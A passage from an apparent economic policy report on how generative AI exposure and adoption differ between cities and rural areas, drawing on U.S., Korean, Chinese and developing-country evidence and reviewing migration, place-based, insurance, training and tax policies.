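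The gap is smaller in the United States. *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts*, published in 2025 by Brookings, a Washington research institute, puts exposure at 35% in metropolitan areas and 30% elsewhere. Exposure is 43% in San Jose, in Silicon Valley, and 31% in Las Vegas. Part of the contrast with the OECD's figures may come from how exposure is measured. Brookings averages the exposure ratings of all local jobs, whereas the OECD counts workers for whom AI could speed up more than 20% of tasks. The OECD's figures therefore include a worker at 21% but leave out one at 19%, although their exposure is nearly the same.

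Brookings's 2019 study of robots and older software found almost the opposite pattern. Small towns with few graduates looked most vulnerable, especially in the South and the industrial Midwest. The places have changed little since then, but the ranking reversed because generative AI does office tasks that earlier machines could not and does little of the manual work they could do. The table illustrates this with invented scores for a town and a city.

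| Type of work | Town: share of jobs | City: share of jobs | Score for robots and older software | Score for generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office and professional | 25% | 45% | 20 | 60 |
| Factory, farm and driving | 35% | 15% | 70 | 10 |
| Services in person | 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 |
| Town's average score | | | 45.5 | 26.5 |
| City's average score | | | 35.5 | 36.5 |

The town scores 10 points higher on the older technologies and 10 points lower on generative AI, even though nobody has changed jobs. The OECD finds the same reversal across its regions, with a few exceptions such as Sicily and Andalusia, which score low on both measures.

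The OECD's figures of 32% and 21% cover only what ChatGPT 3.5 could do by itself. With specialised software built around such a model, the share of workers who could do at least half their tasks in half the time rises from 1% to 39%. By region, that share ranges from 16% in Guerrero, in southern Mexico, to 77% in Greater London. Cities are more exposed in both sets of figures, and the second set is probably closer to what current AI can do, because agentic AI systems, which plan and carry out a whole sequence of tasks, are now in use.

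Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026) present a newer American measure in *The political geography of AI exposure*. They scored occupations by how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, giving double weight to uses in which Claude completes a task with little human input. They then weighted the scores by each county's mix of jobs. Massachusetts, New York, California and the Washington, D.C. area score between 13% and 17%, while Nevada, Mississippi, Wyoming and North Dakota score 10% or 11%.

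This measure still assumes that an accountant in Wyoming uses Claude as much as one in Boston. If rural accountants use it less, the difference between the two places is larger than the scores suggest.

### Use is more urban than exposure

In *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies*, Misra, Wang and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) estimate actual AI use in every American county. They put the share of working-age people who use AI tools at 32.9% in metropolitan counties, 21.8% in nonmetropolitan counties whose towns have between 5,000 and 50,000 residents in total, and 16.2% in rural counties.

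Misra and colleagues started from anonymised records of people using services such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, mostly on desktop and laptop computers. Many counties have too few users for a reliable figure, so the model combines each county's own records with those of its neighbours, the pattern in its state, the ages of its residents and whether it is metropolitan, small-town or rural. It gives a county's own records more weight when there are more of them. New York County's estimate comes largely from its own records, while that of Harding County, New Mexico, with 635 residents, comes almost entirely from the other information. The team then adjusted for local access to computers, phones and broadband, and scaled the results to match a national figure of about 31%.

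The estimates for small rural counties are weak evidence about those counties because the model assumes they resemble other rural places, so its output will tend to show that they do. Misra and colleagues tested the model by removing one state at a time and predicting its counties from the rest of the country. The predictions differed from the full estimates by an average of two percentage points, but the test covered only counties with more than 10,000 regular users in the data. There is also no independent count of AI users by county to compare with the results. The adjustment for people who use AI mainly on a phone is approximate, and these users may be more common in rural areas.

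Even so, a gap of almost 17 points is too large to dismiss, and the local mix of jobs explains only a small part of it. If AI use were proportional to exposure as Brookings measures it, a rate of 32.9% in metropolitan counties would correspond to about 28% in rural ones (32.9 × 30/35), but Misra and colleagues estimate 16.2%. The comparison is rough, because one source covers workers and the other all working-age people, but it suggests that rural workers use AI less than expected from their occupations.

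Age is one likely reason AI use is higher in some counties than in others. Among counties with at least 10,000 working-age residents, 13 of the 15 with the highest use are in the top 5% for their share of people aged 18 to 24. Most are college towns. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* puts average use at 28.6% in counties with many residents of that age and 20.3% in others. The report's model uses age to estimate use, so it would produce some of this pattern even where there are few local records.

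Use of generative AI also differs among large cities. Washington, with its government offices, law firms and consultancies, ranks first among the 35 largest metropolitan areas, and Dallas, Houston, Miami and Atlanta also rank high. Older industrial cities tend to rank lower. Among counties of the same type with similar ages and incomes, use is higher where more jobs are in professional services, information, finance and health care. It is lower where more are in manufacturing, farming, construction or mining, so a big factory city can use AI less than a small university town.

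Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026 found that Claude use per person was growing faster in American states where it had been low, and projected that the states could reach similar levels within two to five years. It found no such convergence between countries, and people in richer countries still used Claude far more. The projection is based on only a few months of data about one company's products. States could also converge without their rural areas catching up, since more use in Atlanta alone would raise Georgia's average.

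### Jobs in South Korea since 2023

The use of a technology does not show whether people gain or lose work from it. On 15 September 2026, the Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, published one of the first regional studies of employment since generative AI spread. According to a newspaper account, Hankyoreh's *韓国、ＡＩ普及で首都圏への雇用集中がさらに深刻化* (2026), the bank's economists distinguished three types of AI: generative, agentic and physical, the last of which uses sensors and motors to act in the real world, as in robots.

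The bank scored occupations for exposure to generative and agentic AI and to physical AI, then weighted the scores by the jobs in each of 17 cities and provinces. Seoul is the most exposed to generative and agentic AI, followed by Sejong, a planned city that houses many government ministries, and Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul. North Gyeongsang, South Jeolla, North Chungcheong and Ulsan, all outside the capital region, are the most exposed to physical AI. The rankings differ because these places have different mixes of jobs.

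| Occupations | Type of AI they are most exposed to | Share of jobs in the capital region | Share elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | Generative | 20.2% | 15.8% |
| Sales workers | Generative | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Professionals | Agentic | 28.1% | 18.0% |
| Managers | Agentic | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Machine operators | Physical | 8.1% | 12.0% |
| Labourers | Physical | 12.7% | 14.6% |
| Service workers | Physical | 12.2% | 13.1% |

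In the three years from 2023, the number of people aged 15 to 59 working in the third of occupations most exposed to generative AI grew by 247,000. The capital region gained 199,000 of these jobs, or 81%. In 2025, the region gained 93,000 of the 105,000 jobs (88%) added in occupations highly exposed to agentic AI.

The capital region would have gained more than half of these jobs even if they had grown at the same rate everywhere. If it has half of all Korean workers, which is close to the truth, the shares in the table give it about 59% of the country's clerks, professionals and managers. If the exposed occupations are spread in the same way, gaining 81% of the added jobs means they grew about three times as fast in the capital region as elsewhere.

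It is harder to say how much of this growth came from AI. *AI가 만든 일자리 25만개⋯신입사원 몫은 줄었다* (홍, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI is 2.5 times as high in Seoul as in large provincial cities. The bank thinks differences in AI use and computing skills probably explain the concentration of new jobs. But Seoul has attracted professionals for decades, and much of the country's booming semiconductor industry is nearby. Growth in the same occupations before 2023 would be a useful comparison.

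A further result makes AI a more plausible cause. 정 (2026) reports in *"AI가 지역-세대 간 노동 양극화 키운다" 한은의 경고* that employment in the capital region grew faster in occupations with higher exposure to AI, while the rest of the country showed no such pattern. General migration to Seoul would not by itself explain this, but an expansion of the city's office industries for reasons unrelated to AI would. Firms in the capital region also reported worse labour shortages than firms elsewhere, and there were early signs of rising wages. Both fit strong demand for experienced staff.

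People in their twenties lost jobs in the exposed occupations to a similar extent inside and outside the capital region. Total employment in these occupations rose, so older workers' gains exceeded the net increase. An earlier Bank of Korea report, summarised in Xinhua's *AI proliferation threatens S. Korean youth jobs, central bank report warns* (2026), found that 285,000 fewer young people were in work than four years before. Industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 268,000 of the lost jobs, while employment of people in their fifties grew in the same industries. The fall in youth employment was severe where firms used AI to replace tasks but limited where they used it to help staff.

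South Korea has fewer young people each year, so some of the decline would have happened without AI. But a shrinking population alone would not explain why the losses were so concentrated in exposed industries, or why they depended on how firms used AI. Barreto and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others that found a similar pattern in the United States. Employment of early-career workers fell in the occupations most exposed to generative AI, relative to less exposed ones, while overall employment kept growing.

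These losses could eventually affect migration, because young adults are the most likely to move to a large city. If Seoul has fewer first jobs, some graduates may stay in the provinces, but they might not find work, since the same jobs are disappearing there too.

Physical AI could also widen the gap. Jobs exposed to it have been declining for years in both the capital region and the provinces, but the provinces depend on them more. The bank warns that if the technology advances faster, the provinces could lose jobs in factories, transport, hotels and restaurants. In that case, generative AI would add office jobs in Seoul while robots removed manual jobs in places such as Ulsan, the centre of the Korean car industry.

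South Korea may be an unusual case. 서울신문's *AI가 바꿀 일자리, 한국은 3개 중 1개…34개국 중 꼴찌권* (2026) reports that 34.2% of the country's jobs are exposed to generative AI, which ranks it 33rd of 34 OECD countries, partly because it has so much manufacturing. Exposed jobs might grow in more places in a country whose provincial cities have more offices and fewer factories.

### Places with high exposure and little room to adapt

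Losing a job does less harm to someone with savings, skills that other employers want and many employers nearby. In a January 2026 Brookings study, Sam Manning, Tomás Aguirre, Mark Muro and colleagues combined these factors with age to measure how well American workers could adapt if AI displaced them. They found that 26.5 million of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI had above-average capacity to adapt. Programmers, lawyers and financial analysts are typical of this group, and many of them live in large, expensive cities.

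Another 6.1 million workers, about 4% of the workforce, had high exposure and low capacity. Most had clerical and administrative jobs, and 86% were women. They made up the largest shares of local employment in smaller cities, especially college towns and state capitals in the Mountain West and the Midwest. A university or state government employs many administrators and secretaries, but a small city may have few other offices that could hire them.

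This complicates the earlier finding that towns with universities recover better from industrial decline. When a factory closes, a university is a separate employer whose jobs are safe, but it offers less protection when it automates its own office work. College towns also have some of the highest AI use in the country, though much of that use comes from students and may have little to do with university administration.

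The measure probably overstates how safe the large cities are. It counts programmers as adaptable partly because many other employers need their skills. That helps when one firm cuts jobs, but if AI reduces demand for programmers everywhere at once, those employers will not be hiring either. Programmers in San Jose would still have their savings, but they would face much the same problem as toolmakers in a town where every factory installs robots.

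### Cities and villages in developing economies

Most jobs in poor countries involve little of the work that generative AI does. The OECD cites estimates that around 25% of workers in India and 65% in the United States are exposed to AI. More than two-fifths of Indian workers are in farming, so exposure must differ widely between a village and a software district in Bengaluru.

Across the EU, exposure to generative AI differs more between countries' rural areas than between their cities. The OECD projects that in the near future 53% of city workers in Romania and 64% in Sweden would be highly exposed, with most other EU countries in between. The rural shares span 31 percentage points, almost three times as much, from Romania at the lowest to the Netherlands at the highest. The gap between cities and rural areas is nearly 35 points in Romania but less than 8 in Belgium. Office work in the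 cities of poorer countries resembles that in the cities of richer ones, but villages in poorer countries have far fewer clerks, teachers and accountants.

The World Bank estimates that AI complements about 10% of jobs in East Asia and the Pacific, compared with about 30% in advanced economies. A job counts as complementary if AI is likely to make the worker more productive while leaving a person in charge, as with an engineer or a doctor. By this estimate, developing economies have less to gain, and most of their gains are likely to go to the cities where such people work.

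The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, reached a different result in 2023. The OECD reports that it found generative AI could assist workers in 13% of jobs worldwide and 13.4% in high-income countries. Jobs that AI could largely take over made up 2.3% worldwide and 5.1% in high-income countries. The two estimates cover different regions and use different definitions of the jobs AI could help with. Neither suggests that large numbers of jobs in poor countries are at immediate risk from generative AI, but the size of the potential benefit remains uncertain.

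Workers can gain from AI only if they can use it. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated in 2024 that 83% of the world's urban residents and 48% of rural residents used the internet. Someone who shares a phone with family and pays for data by the megabyte can ask a chatbot about a crop disease but cannot easily use it to run a bookkeeping business. Places still without internet coverage could miss the gains from generative AI, as unconnected places in Africa missed the gains from fast internet.

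Cities that export office services face a more direct risk. In the Philippines, call centres and similar firms cluster in Manila and a few other cities, such as Cebu. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, whose employer gave them an AI assistant. In the 2023 version of the study, agents resolved 14% more problems per hour on average, and those with the least experience or skill improved by 34%.

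The same result can help or harm the city, depending on demand. If the number of customer calls stays the same, a 14% gain in output per hour lets 88 agents do the work of 100, so a city with 100,000 agents would lose about 12,000 jobs. The city could keep those jobs if lower costs brought in enough new clients, but rival cities can buy the same assistant. Foreign clients may also replace agents with software altogether, much as American factories with robots can stop buying parts from Mexico. The study covers assistants that suggest replies to a human agent, and newer systems that handle a whole conversation could displace many more agents.

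### Why cities might gain most

Economists disagree about how generative AI will affect the gap between regions, and the evidence supports three forecasts. The first is that cities will gain most because they adopt AI sooner and have more people whose work it complements. The Korean job figures fit this forecast, as does the earlier finding by Barreto and colleagues that regions exposed to digital technology added jobs between 2012 and 2017. The OECD (2024) warned that generative AI could widen the digital divide between urban and rural areas.

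Agglomeration could strengthen the effect. The Bank of Korea expects that AI may reinforce the concentration of knowledge services and chip-making around Seoul (김, 2026, *신현송 총재 “지역경제 재설계에 AI 생산성 달려”*). A firm building a product with AI needs engineers, lawyers who know the rules and customers willing to try it, all of whom are easier to find in a large city.

Low prices for AI could also help city workers keep their jobs. In the earlier factory example, jobs increased only if each 1% cut in price raised sales by more than about 5.6%, and larger savings lowered this threshold. If labour makes up 70% of a consultancy's costs and AI saves 80% of the cost of the tasks it takes over, the threshold is only about 1.8% (1 ÷ (0.7 × 0.8)). Clients might well buy that much more advice, although demand for routine work such as tax returns probably responds much less to price.

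### Why cities might lose most

In the second forecast, high exposure leads to heavy losses because AI replaces office workers instead of assisting them. The falling number of young people in exposed jobs may be the first sign. Employers often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, so a city's total employment can keep growing while its firms learn to manage with fewer people. Agentic AI makes replacement more likely than the chatbots behind the OECD's scores do, because a firm can give it an entire assignment.

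Huang's results for AI before ChatGPT also suggest this, since employment rates fell in the more exposed American areas relative to similar ones. Cities could then lose local service jobs too. Moretti's original multiplier for skilled jobs implies that a city that lost 10,000 programmers and analysts could lose 25,000 more jobs in local services such as restaurants and shops, though the later estimates imply fewer than 10,000.

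A narrower gap would not necessarily leave rural areas better off, because the gap could narrow only because city workers had become poorer. Rural residents would suffer less direct displacement, but many depend on pensions, public salaries and grants that governments pay partly from taxes collected in cities.

The evidence so far counts against this forecast. In South Korea, employment grew in the occupations most exposed to generative AI, and Barreto and colleagues cite research from 2025 that links firms' adoption of AI to job growth in highly exposed occupations. These results come from the first few years of generative AI, when systems were less capable than they are today.

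### Why the gap might narrow

The third forecast is based on the idea that AI supplies expertise that small places lack. A nurse in a remote clinic could interpret test results that now go to a city hospital, or a builder could prepare a tender without a consultant. Large cities already have many specialists, so extra advice is worth less there.

Studies of individual workers provide some support for this. The least experienced call-centre agents gained most from their AI assistant. 서, 오 and 윤 (2026) found in *AI 도입은 생산성을 높이는가?* that AI cut Korean users' working time by 3.8% on average, about an hour and a half a week, and by more for less skilled workers. If such workers are more common outside the capital, the same tool should raise productivity more there. The Bank of Korea lists this as an opportunity for provincial service firms and suggests that better jobs could persuade more young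 people to stay.

Rural Americans use AI about half as much as those in metropolitan areas, which limits how much they can gain from it. Saving time also does not always raise output. Finishing an order form ten minutes early gives a shop assistant a break, but it does not benefit the shop unless there are more customers to serve. A nurse may need legal permission to act on a result as well as the knowledge to interpret it.

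Expertise can also reach a small town without creating work there. If a software company in the capital sells an AI bookkeeping service for a tenth of what the local bookkeeper charges, the town's shops save money but the bookkeeper loses clients. Chinese highways had a similar effect when they let city factories undercut those in small counties. Residents gain as customers, but the gap in jobs widens. AI narrows that gap only when the people who use it to do the work live locally.

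### What would tell the forecasts apart

The forecasts differ in what they imply for jobs and pay in each kind of place.

| Forecast | Exposed occupations | Pay | Local services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities gain most | Jobs grow faster in cities than before AI spread | Rises faster in cities, even after rent | Restaurants and shops expand in cities |
| Cities lose most | Jobs fall in cities, including among experienced workers | Falls in cities relative to elsewhere | Restaurants and shops shrink in cities |
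| The gap narrows | Jobs grow outside large cities where people use AI | Rises most for less skilled workers outside large cities | Clinics and small firms elsewhere offer more and hire more |

Researchers would need records that follow individuals from several years before 2023 and include their age, occupation and home region. Regional totals such as the Korean ones cannot show whether Seoul's new professionals came from the provinces, from university or from other jobs in the city. These totals also leave out rent, which could absorb much of a rise in city wages.

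Better data on AI use are just as important. Microsoft's county estimates depend partly on age and county type, so they could be linked to employment only because young, urban places were growing anyway. A regular survey of firms could avoid this problem by recording which tasks each workplace has given to AI, whether a person still does part of them, and where its customers are. The data on customers would show whether city firms are taking work from small towns.

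It may take several years of data to tell how generative AI affects the regional gap. At the symposium where the bank presented its study, its governor, Shin Hyun-song, said that factories gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric power in the late nineteenth century. Productivity rose substantially only after owners rearranged their factories to suit electricity. If firms have to reorganise in the same way around AI, the places that eventually gain most may differ from those that added jobs in the first three years.

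## What governments in developing economies can do

Governments have to choose policies before they know which places generative AI will benefit. One basic choice is between helping people move to places with jobs (people-based policy) and bringing jobs to where they already live (place-based policy). Most countries do some of both, but money spent on housing in the capital cannot also pay for an industrial site in the interior.

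### Lu Ming's case for letting large cities grow

In *AI时代的新型城镇化与政府的角色*, the Shanghai economist Lu Ming (2026) predicts that AI will draw China's population further towards the coast, large cities and city centres. Machines most easily take over tasks that follow stable rules. Such tasks are common in factories, and Chinese manufacturing employment has been falling since about 2015. Lu Ming expects new jobs to come mainly from services that involve irregular tasks and contact with people. These services do best where many customers live close together.

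A machine that sweeps floors all day can earn back its price, but a care home needs many different tasks done, each only occasionally. Lu Ming pointed out at a conference in September 2026 that every extra ability makes the machine more expensive.

Lu Ming's evidence comes from China's 2010 and 2020 censuses. Over that decade, population grew most in the coastal city clusters. The north-east lost people, but its main cities, such as Shenyang and Dalian, still attracted migrants, and Harbin's central districts grew even though the city as a whole shrank. These trends began before generative AI, so they show only that people were already concentrating in cities. The forecast also depends on city incomes, because restaurants and carers need customers who can pay. Lu Ming accepts that large job losses could reduce spending and lead to further job losses.

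In *AI时代的治理转型* (2026), Lu Ming recommends that large cities stop limiting arrivals and expand schools, housing and health care. Small factory cities would receive transfers from higher levels of government to keep public services such as clinics and schools running, but the policy would not try to replace their factories. Lu Ming added in an interview with the *Securities Times* (2026) that, as people move, quotas for building land should shift from shrinking places to growing cities.

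More than 250 million people in China live long-term in towns where they lack household registration, which limits their access to public services, according to China.com.cn's *心安即是家！国务院发文* (2026). In May 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an opinion telling cities to provide basic services to everyone who lives there. Cities may still ration services for a time by how long people have worked or lived there, and the largest must keep to population targets. Limits on access may therefore last longest in the cities that Lu Ming most wants to open to migrants.

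### What happened when China relaxed its limits

In 2014 China removed most registration barriers in cities with fewer than 5 million urban residents. An, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Labor Market Effect of Relaxing Internal Migration Restrictions*, compared these cities with larger ones. The wages of migrants who already lived in the smaller cities fell by 2.6% to 7.9% relative to those of migrants in the larger ones, but the change did not reduce locally registered residents' wages. New migrants seem to have competed mainly with earlier migrants.

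Hu, Lu and Zeng (2025) found less favourable results for locally registered residents, who reported lower well-being after the reform, especially if they were younger or poorer. These residents also had worse job outcomes, less access to public services and more exposure to crime. The two studies disagree about jobs, perhaps because one measures wages and the other a wider set of outcomes. The loss of access to services supports Lu Ming's advice to build schools and clinics as people arrive, and suggests that a city that admits people without doing so will face opposition.

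Lai and Qiu (2024), in *From Settlement to Stability*, found that the reform reduced labour unrest in small and medium-sized cities, although officials sometimes fear that opening cities to migrants will make them unstable. One reason may be that migrants who expected to stay depended more on the state.

Migration can also help the places people leave. In *Rural-Urban Migration and Market Integration*, Egger, Faber and colleagues (2025) studied registration reforms in China that affected moves from about 1,650 rural counties to 1,000 urban destinations. When a reform allowed another 10% of a county's people to register in a given city, migration to that city rose by about 3% and investment from the city into the county rose by 4.5% over five years. Trade between them rose by 1.5% over four years.

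Migrants seem to have acted as go-betweens. In Shaji, a village in Jiangsu, a worker who had returned from Shanghai with samples of Ikea flat-pack furniture started a workshop, and the village became a centre for selling furniture online. Highways made it cheaper for city factories to reach small counties, whereas migrants also helped rural producers find city buyers. But on average, the cities gained more access to trade and investment than the rural counties did.

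Easier migration can also draw talent away from rural areas and leave poor regions with fewer graduates. Pan (2025), in *Migration Restrictions, College Choices, and Spatial Skill Sorting*, used Chinese college admissions from 2005 to 2011 and found that registration reforms helped colleges in the reformed cities attract stronger students, with the largest gains in cities richer than the students' home regions.

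### Why travel subsidies failed at scale in Bangladesh

Being allowed to move does little for a family that cannot pay for the journey. In northern Bangladesh, farm work is scarce and food is expensive before the main harvest, so many poor families go hungry each autumn even though there is work elsewhere. In 2008, Bryan, Chowdhury and Mobarak offered randomly chosen households $8.50 if someone left to look for work (*Under-investment in a Profitable Technology*, 2014). The offer led 22% of households to send a migrant who would otherwise have stayed. These families had been reluctant partly because a failed trip is dangerous for people who barely have enough to eat.

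Among households that accepted a migration subsidy, spending rose by 30% and food intake by 500 calories per person per day, according to IGC (2019), a research centre that works on growth in poor countries. Some were still migrating more often three years later. A later experiment varied how many households in each village were offered the subsidy. Farm wages in the home villages rose, and families without an offer also benefited, according to J-PAL's *Migration Subsidies and Rural Labor Markets in Bangladesh*.

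The charity Evidence Action expanded the scheme as No Lean Season and offered loans to more than 150,000 households a year in 2017 and 2018. The pilots had raised the share of households sending a migrant by 25 to 40 percentage points. Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues (*Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale*, 2023) found that the expanded scheme raised it by at most 12 points in the original districts in 2018, and found no rise in neighbouring districts that joined later.

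Mitchell and colleagues attribute much of the decline to the lender judging its staff by the number of loans they made. In a hypothetical village of 100 households, 35 will send a migrant anyway, 25 will do so only with a loan and 40 never will. A loan officer who visits every household adds 25 migrants. An officer with time for only 35 visits can be sure of 35 loans by visiting the families that already plan to send a migrant, but those loans add no migrants.

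The survey evidence fits this explanation. Only just over half of the eligible households in 2018 remembered an offer, and those most likely to migrate anyway were more likely to remember one. But households may misremember whether an officer visited them, and the explanation does not explain the complete lack of effect in the new districts. Migrants did not seem to be taking one another's jobs, since people in villages near many loan recipients migrated slightly more.

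Evidence Action closed the scheme in 2019, soon after ending its partnership with the organisation that ran it locally. The charity evaluator GiveWell reports that the end of the partnership was the deciding factor. GiveWell reviewed four studies of such subsidies, of which two found that they increased migration and two did not.

The same problem could affect other schemes. Barreto and colleagues report that Austria, for example, pays unemployed people who accept distant jobs up to €260 a month for travel and €400 for a second home. Officials can check that the job exists, but they cannot know whether the person would have taken it without the money.

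### Bringing jobs to lagging regions

Internal migration is low in most OECD countries, often below 3% of the population a year, which Barreto and colleagues see as a reason for place-based policy. If workers stay after local employers cut jobs, low pay and unemployment can persist in the area for a decade or longer.

Place-based spending can also disappoint. A subsidised factory may have moved from the next district, and newcomers may take its jobs. Poor regions often lack the staff to plan and run large projects. A government may also choose places to win votes rather than for their economic prospects.

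홍 reports that the Bank of Korea recommends investing outside the capital region in AI training, innovative service firms, start-ups and regional universities. The bank reasons that AI could raise productivity most where skilled people are scarce. This is a forecast, and in the bank's own figures, job growth is concentrated around Seoul. South Korea had already moved public institutions to new "innovation cities" outside the capital region, which did not prevent this concentration but may have reduced it. A poorer country would also have less money to spend on each region.

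Many developing economies use special economic zones, areas where firms get lower taxes, simpler rules or better infrastructure. The best results come from China. *The Economic Impact of Special Economic Zones* (Jin Wang, 2013) compared municipalities that gained a zone early with those that gained one later. Zones attracted foreign investment and raised wages more than they raised the local cost of living. The later zones brought smaller benefits and distorted firms' choice of location more.

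Yi Lu, Jin Wang and Lianming Zhu found in 2019 that Chinese zones also raised employment, with larger effects in industries that use a lot of machinery. A government that wants jobs may therefore get fewer than it would expect from the investment figures.

Tax breaks alone have done little for some remote regions. Indonesia offered them to firms in selected districts of its outer islands, far from the main markets on Java. Alexander Rothenberg and colleagues found in *When Regional Policies Fail* (2017) that these districts did no better than similar ones, and did worse on some measures. India had more success with tax exemptions in the Himalayan states of Uttarakhand and Himachal Pradesh. Ritam Chaurey found in *Location-Based Tax Incentives* (2017) that factory employment there rose sharply, with no sign that firms had just moved from neighbouring states. Both states border the crowded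 plains of northern India, so better market access may explain part of the difference.

### When roads and cables help

A new road helps a region that can produce goods at a competitive cost. It is more likely to harm a place whose factories survive because distance keeps city goods expensive, as happened in many small Chinese counties. Before building, a ministry could list the main local products and compare their cost with the price of the same goods in the nearest city plus the new, lower cost of transport. If a county brewery sells beer at $1.00 a bottle and city beer will soon arrive for $0.80, the brewery will probably close.

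Supplying electricity along with a road can change how the road affects local jobs. Niclas Moneke (2020), in *Can Big Push Infrastructure Unlock Development?*, compared Ethiopian districts that gained only a road with those that gained both a road and a power supply. Roads alone moved workers from manufacturing into services, but manufacturing employment grew where electricity came too. A workshop with electric machines has a better chance against city competitors than one that relies on hand tools.

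Businesses need reliable electricity as well as fast internet. A fruit packer who can reach foreign buyers online still loses the crop if the cold store loses power for six hours a day. But electricity is not enough by itself. Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram (2020) gave randomly chosen rural Kenyan households subsidised electricity connections and found no clear economic gains in the following years. Many families could not afford appliances that would have earned them money.

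Workers also need skills. Peru gave laptops to children in hundreds of rural primary schools but changed little about the teaching, and Julián Cristia and colleagues found no improvement in the children's mathematics or language scores. This is only indirect evidence about workers, but it fits the results from Africa, where most of the new jobs after submarine cables arrived were in more skilled occupations.

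A government with money for 30 projects could fund one in each of 30 districts, or fund electricity, an internet cable and training together in each of ten. The Ethiopian results favour the second option, even though it leaves 20 districts waiting.

### Protecting workers who have no formal contract

Unemployment insurance usually relies on contributions from registered employers and their staff. A street trader has no employer, and someone in an unregistered workshop cannot prove they were dismissed. Informal workers make up almost half of the workforce in much of Latin America and more than two-thirds in Bolivia, Peru and Honduras (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, 2026). The International Labour Organization estimated in 2024 that only about 17% of unemployed people worldwide received unemployment benefits.

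Unemployment insurance for formal workers is still useful because they are more exposed to AI than informal workers. Some economists worry that where informal work is common, benefits would pay people to work off the books. François Gerard and Gustavo Gonzaga (2021) tested this with Brazilian records. Benefits did slow the return to formal jobs, but at a lower cost than in the United States, because many recipients would not have found a formal job quickly anyway.

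Lu Ming argues that China's unemployment insurance gives professionals little protection against AI because benefits bear little relation to contributions. Lu Ming would link benefits to contributions up to a ceiling and make pension rights fully portable between regions. Portable rights would help anyone who moves. Higher benefits for professionals would mostly go to people in large cities, though the recipients' own contributions would fund them.

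Cash transfers reach people whom insurance doesn't cover. Dennis Egger and colleagues (2022) studied one-time payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households in rural Kenya. Each dollar raised total local income by about $2.50, because recipients spent money with neighbours and local shops, and prices hardly rose. Similar transfers could offset some of the spending a town loses when a factory cuts staff. But a foreign charity funded the Kenyan payments, whereas a government that funds transfers through taxes reduces spending elsewhere, ideally in richer regions.

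Public works programmes offer a wage to anyone willing to do manual work, so officials don't have to check who is poor or unemployed. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar (2023) found that a better payment system for India's rural job guarantee raised participating households' earnings by 14%. Most of the gain (86%) came from outside the programme, mainly because private employers paid more and hired more. But Kathleen Beegle and colleagues (2017) found that a public works programme in Malawi did not improve food security. Such schemes suit farm labourers displaced by harvesters better than they suit former office clerks.

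Training is popular with governments, but its average results are weak. David McKenzie's review *How Effective Are Active Labor Market Policies in Developing Countries?* (2017) found that for every 100 people offered vocational training, only about two more were in work afterwards. Some programmes do much better. Orazio Attanasio and colleagues (2011) found that young Colombian women who won a training place by lottery earned almost 20% more than those who did not, mostly because of formal jobs. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Evidence in Labor Market Policies and Implications for Brazil* (2025) favours training that matches employers' needs.

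Most of the trainees in these programmes were young, so the results are weak evidence of how training would affect a 50-year-old machine operator. Training also cannot create vacancies in a town that has none. If the government pays colleges for each graduate who finds work, the colleges have the same incentive as the Bangladeshi loan officers to choose people who would have succeeded anyway.

### A model of AI and informal work

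How much protection people will need depends partly on whether AI replaces formal workers or makes them more useful. Montes-Rojas and colleagues explore this with a model, so their results follow from its assumptions and are not measurements. In the model, formal firms use workers, ordinary machines and imported AI, while informal businesses use only labour. Workers can move freely between the formal and informal sectors.

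In the model, the world price of AI then falls by 1%. If AI is a close substitute for formal workers, firms need fewer of them and more people work informally. If AI complements formal workers, formal employment, wages and investment rise. A subsidy for AI could therefore increase or reduce informal work.

In the model, an hour of work pays the same in both sectors, so it cannot represent someone who loses a well-paid office job and earns half as much selling food. It also has no regions. But formal offices are mostly in cities, so if AI replaces their staff, informal work would probably grow there first.

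### Taxes and subsidies that change which machines firms buy

A firm that installs a robot does not pay for the years of earnings its laid-off workers lose or the sales local shops lose. This is the main argument for taxing robots. Many governments instead tax wages and exempt machinery. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) puts the effective American tax rate at more than 25% on labour and about 5% on software and equipment.

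A payroll tax can lead a firm to buy the packing machine described earlier, which costs $20,000 a year and does the work of two people. If each person earns $9,000 a year, the firm saves $2,000 by keeping them. A 25% payroll tax raises their combined cost to $22,500, so the firm saves $2,500 by buying the machine and cutting both jobs.

There are good reasons to keep a robot tax low. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning (2023), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, calculated that the best rate for the United States would be between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. A tariff on robots would raise costs for exporters, which could lose orders to automated competitors abroad. In Brazil, cheaper robots and tools together raised estimated output far more than they lowered employment. Customs officers would struggle to tell a job-destroying robot from a useful tool, and generative AI is sold by subscription,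 so it doesn't pass through customs. Removing tax breaks that favour machines over people avoids some of these problems.

Governments can also support tools that help workers. Lu Ming contrasts two strategies for AI. A country can let the market decide and redistribute income afterwards, or it can make AI cheap and easy to use from the start so that more workers share in the gains. Lu Ming prefers the second and thinks China is closer to it.

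Cheap access to AI does not guarantee that weaker workers benefit. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Nicholas Otis and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser on their phones. It had no clear effect on average. Businesses that were already doing well improved by about 15%, while struggling ones did about 8% worse, perhaps because their owners asked for help with harder problems. The call-centre assistant, which helped the weakest workers most, suggested replies to a narrow set of questions, whereas the business owners had to judge which advice to follow.

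### Fewer factory jobs as a way out of poverty

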